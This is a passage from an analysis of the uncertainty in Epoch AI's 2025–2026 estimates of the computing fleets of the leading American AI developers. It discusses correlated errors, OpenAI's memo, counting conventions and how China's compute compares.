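
The memo could affect the comparison in either direction. OpenAI presumably measured power the same way for both companies. If its figures were for total power, the estimates of both fleets shrink by a similar proportion and OpenAI stays ahead. Epoch AI's models don't link the two companies' estimates in this way, so in about one simulation in ten OpenAI's estimate shrinks by roughly a quarter while Anthropic's stays the same. Linking them would raise the probability that OpenAI led, from 92% to about 94%.

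However, OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate the gap in its memo. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI was arguing that its infrastructure gave it a structural lead while both companies were preparing to sell shares. If it rounded its own capacity up and its rival's down, the two errors have opposite signs. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the probability to 87%, and a correlation of +0.5 raises it to 97%. The case for a large distortion is not very strong, because OpenAI put its rival's power at three quarters of its own even while trying to show a massive lead.

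Evidence from Anthropic and Amazon limits how misleading the memo can be. Albergotti reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (October 2025) that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. An Amazon engineer put the chips' combined peak at 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is a million times the chip's dense 8-bit rating. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was using more than a million of the chips.

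A million Trainium2 chips provide 656,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central estimate implies only about 820,000 of these chips, which is somewhat low. At 871 watts each, a million would use 63% of Anthropic's estimated power, which is within Epoch AI's range of 35–70%. Raising Trainium2's share of power to 63% would lower the estimate of the whole fleet's computing capacity by only about 3%, because Trainium2 provides less computing per megawatt than the other chips.

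The effect on the interval is larger. If Anthropic's total capacity had been 842,000 H100e, the lower end of the interval, only 186,000 H100e of it would have come from TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with its large rentals from Google, so the lower part of the interval deserves less weight than Epoch AI gives it.

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also use the same figures for server power, the overhead factor and the mix of NVIDIA generations. An error in any of these would move both estimates in the same direction, but converting power to computing capacity accounts for less than a third of the variance for OpenAI and a fifth for Anthropic. The resulting correlation is probably between 0.1 and 0.2, which changes the ranking probabilities by only a percentage point or two.

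The estimates of Google's and Meta's fleets both rely on the same estimates of NVIDIA's sales. If NVIDIA's average price had been 10% lower than Epoch AI assumes, every buyer would have received about 11% more chips. NVIDIA supplies 80% of Meta's computing power and 25% of Google's, so the estimate of Meta's owned fleet would rise by 9% and Google's by 3%. Errors in dividing the sales among buyers move the estimates in opposite directions, because chips wrongly assigned to Meta are missing from another buyer's total.

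Some errors in shared data don't affect the estimates for individual companies. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's NVIDIA chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts the excess at about a million H100e, or 5% of the world total. The error did not inflate the estimates for Google's or Meta's fleets.

The estimate for DeepMind could be too high while the estimate for Anthropic is too low, or the reverse, because the two compete for Google's chips. If Anthropic had 200,000 H100e more than estimated, and Google had taken them from DeepMind's share, the two fleets would have been almost equal. The models estimate the two fleets separately, so the 79% chance that DeepMind was ahead is probably too high.

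The estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI are linked less directly. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share partly by comparing Google's research budget and business sales with OpenAI's, so overestimating OpenAI's capacity could lead to overestimating DeepMind's. This hardly affects their ranking, since the medians are only 10% apart. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates, the probability that OpenAI led would be about 65%.

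Correlated errors matter more for the total of all five estimates. If the errors are independent, high and low estimates partly cancel, and the 90% interval for the total is about 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the interval widens to 4.3 to 8.9 million. The correct interval is probably closer to the first, because the largest sources of variance (the splits inside Google and Meta, and Anthropic's power) are mostly independent of each other.

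A longer deployment lag would reduce both the five developers' total and the number of chips running worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million H100e would have been running worldwide if the lag were two quarters everywhere. DeepMind would have had about 1.26 million and Meta's laboratory about 0.84 million. If the estimates for the other three stayed the same, the five developers' share of the world's running chips would rise from 38% to 47%. That is still consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half, but only narrowly.

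### Choices that the intervals leave out

An interval describes uncertainty about one quantity. Someone who defines that quantity differently can get a number far outside the interval, even if they agree on all the facts about the chips.

| Choice | Effect on the published figure |
|---|---|
| 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations | FLOP × about 0.5 |
| Year-end rate instead of annual capacity | × 1.8 to 2.1 |
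| Adding Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models | OpenAI × up to 1.25 |
| Removing Claude sold through cloud companies | Anthropic × about 0.9 |
| Delivered instead of peak FLOP | × 0.05 to 0.18 |
| For comparison: OpenAI's 90% interval | × 0.72 to 1.25 |
| For comparison: DeepMind's 90% interval | × 0.64 to 1.61 |

Number format and the choice between a year-end rate and an annual total each change OpenAI's estimate by more than its full statistical uncertainty. With the same chips, OpenAI's 2025 capacity is 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP as an annual total in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.09 × 10²⁹ as a year-end rate in 8-bit arithmetic, a roughly fourfold difference. Neither choice changes the ranking much, because each changes all five developers' estimates by similar factors.

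The ranking depends on the rules for counting inference, because DeepMind's and Anthropic's totals include inference from models sold through cloud companies and OpenAI's total probably doesn't. Adding 25% to OpenAI's total for Microsoft's service raises the probability that OpenAI led DeepMind from 60% to about 83%, a much larger change than any of the plausible correlations produces. Anyone citing the ranking should therefore state which counting rule it follows.

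This question may become more important because the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud companies may be growing. Epoch AI's rough figures imply a share of about 22% for 2025. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, then running at $30 billion a year, would be about $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI believed the share was somewhat more than a quarter.

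Utilisation has the largest effect, and a difference in utilisation between developers could reverse an apparently safe ranking. If Anthropic's December fleet had run at 18% of peak and OpenAI's at 11%, Anthropic's would have delivered more arithmetic, although OpenAI's had 46% more peak capacity. There is no evidence that the two companies differed by this much, but the 92% probability applies only to their peak capacity.

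### Developers outside the set

All five developers are American. Epoch AI believes they had the most computing capacity of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026, but says the selection largely reflects how far its research has got. It knows the American industry better and in principle wants to include the leading Chinese laboratories. There may also be gaps within the United States, because Epoch AI knows little about the computing that Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, which could be considerable given the companies' size.

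For China, the estimates in H100e describe the country or broad types of use, not individual developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study from April 2026 that estimates how many advanced chips smugglers had brought into China through 2025. The median is 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e, only slightly more than OpenAI's fleet. A single Chinese developer would have needed nearly a third of China's total to match xAI, which gives some support to Epoch AI's choice of the top five. However, the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and the ratio of the high end to the low end is larger than for any of the five American fleets.

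ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same 8-bit definition of an H100e, so its totals are comparable in principle. A companion analysis instead estimates demand by adding up the computing that different activities would need. Its author assigns 45,000 H100e to a category that includes government surveillance, military and industrial systems, and calls this the least certain number. Military use leaves almost no public trace, and searching video from more than 600 million cameras could take far more computing than the author assumes. An estimate of this kind is little help in working out how much capacity a particular developer has.

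Chips in China are also only part of what Chinese developers can use, because they can rent American chips through the cloud. Pilz and colleagues found that China had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and the United States about 75%, but they warn that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a ceiling far above any reported contracts, and the lower one is more likely, according to the post. Renting 670,000 H100e would give Chinese developers the equivalent of about a third of the computing available inside China.

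DeepSeek's disclosures about its training run and its service for users are more specific but much narrower. They show that it had at least a few thousand H100e in early 2025, but not how many other chips it had.
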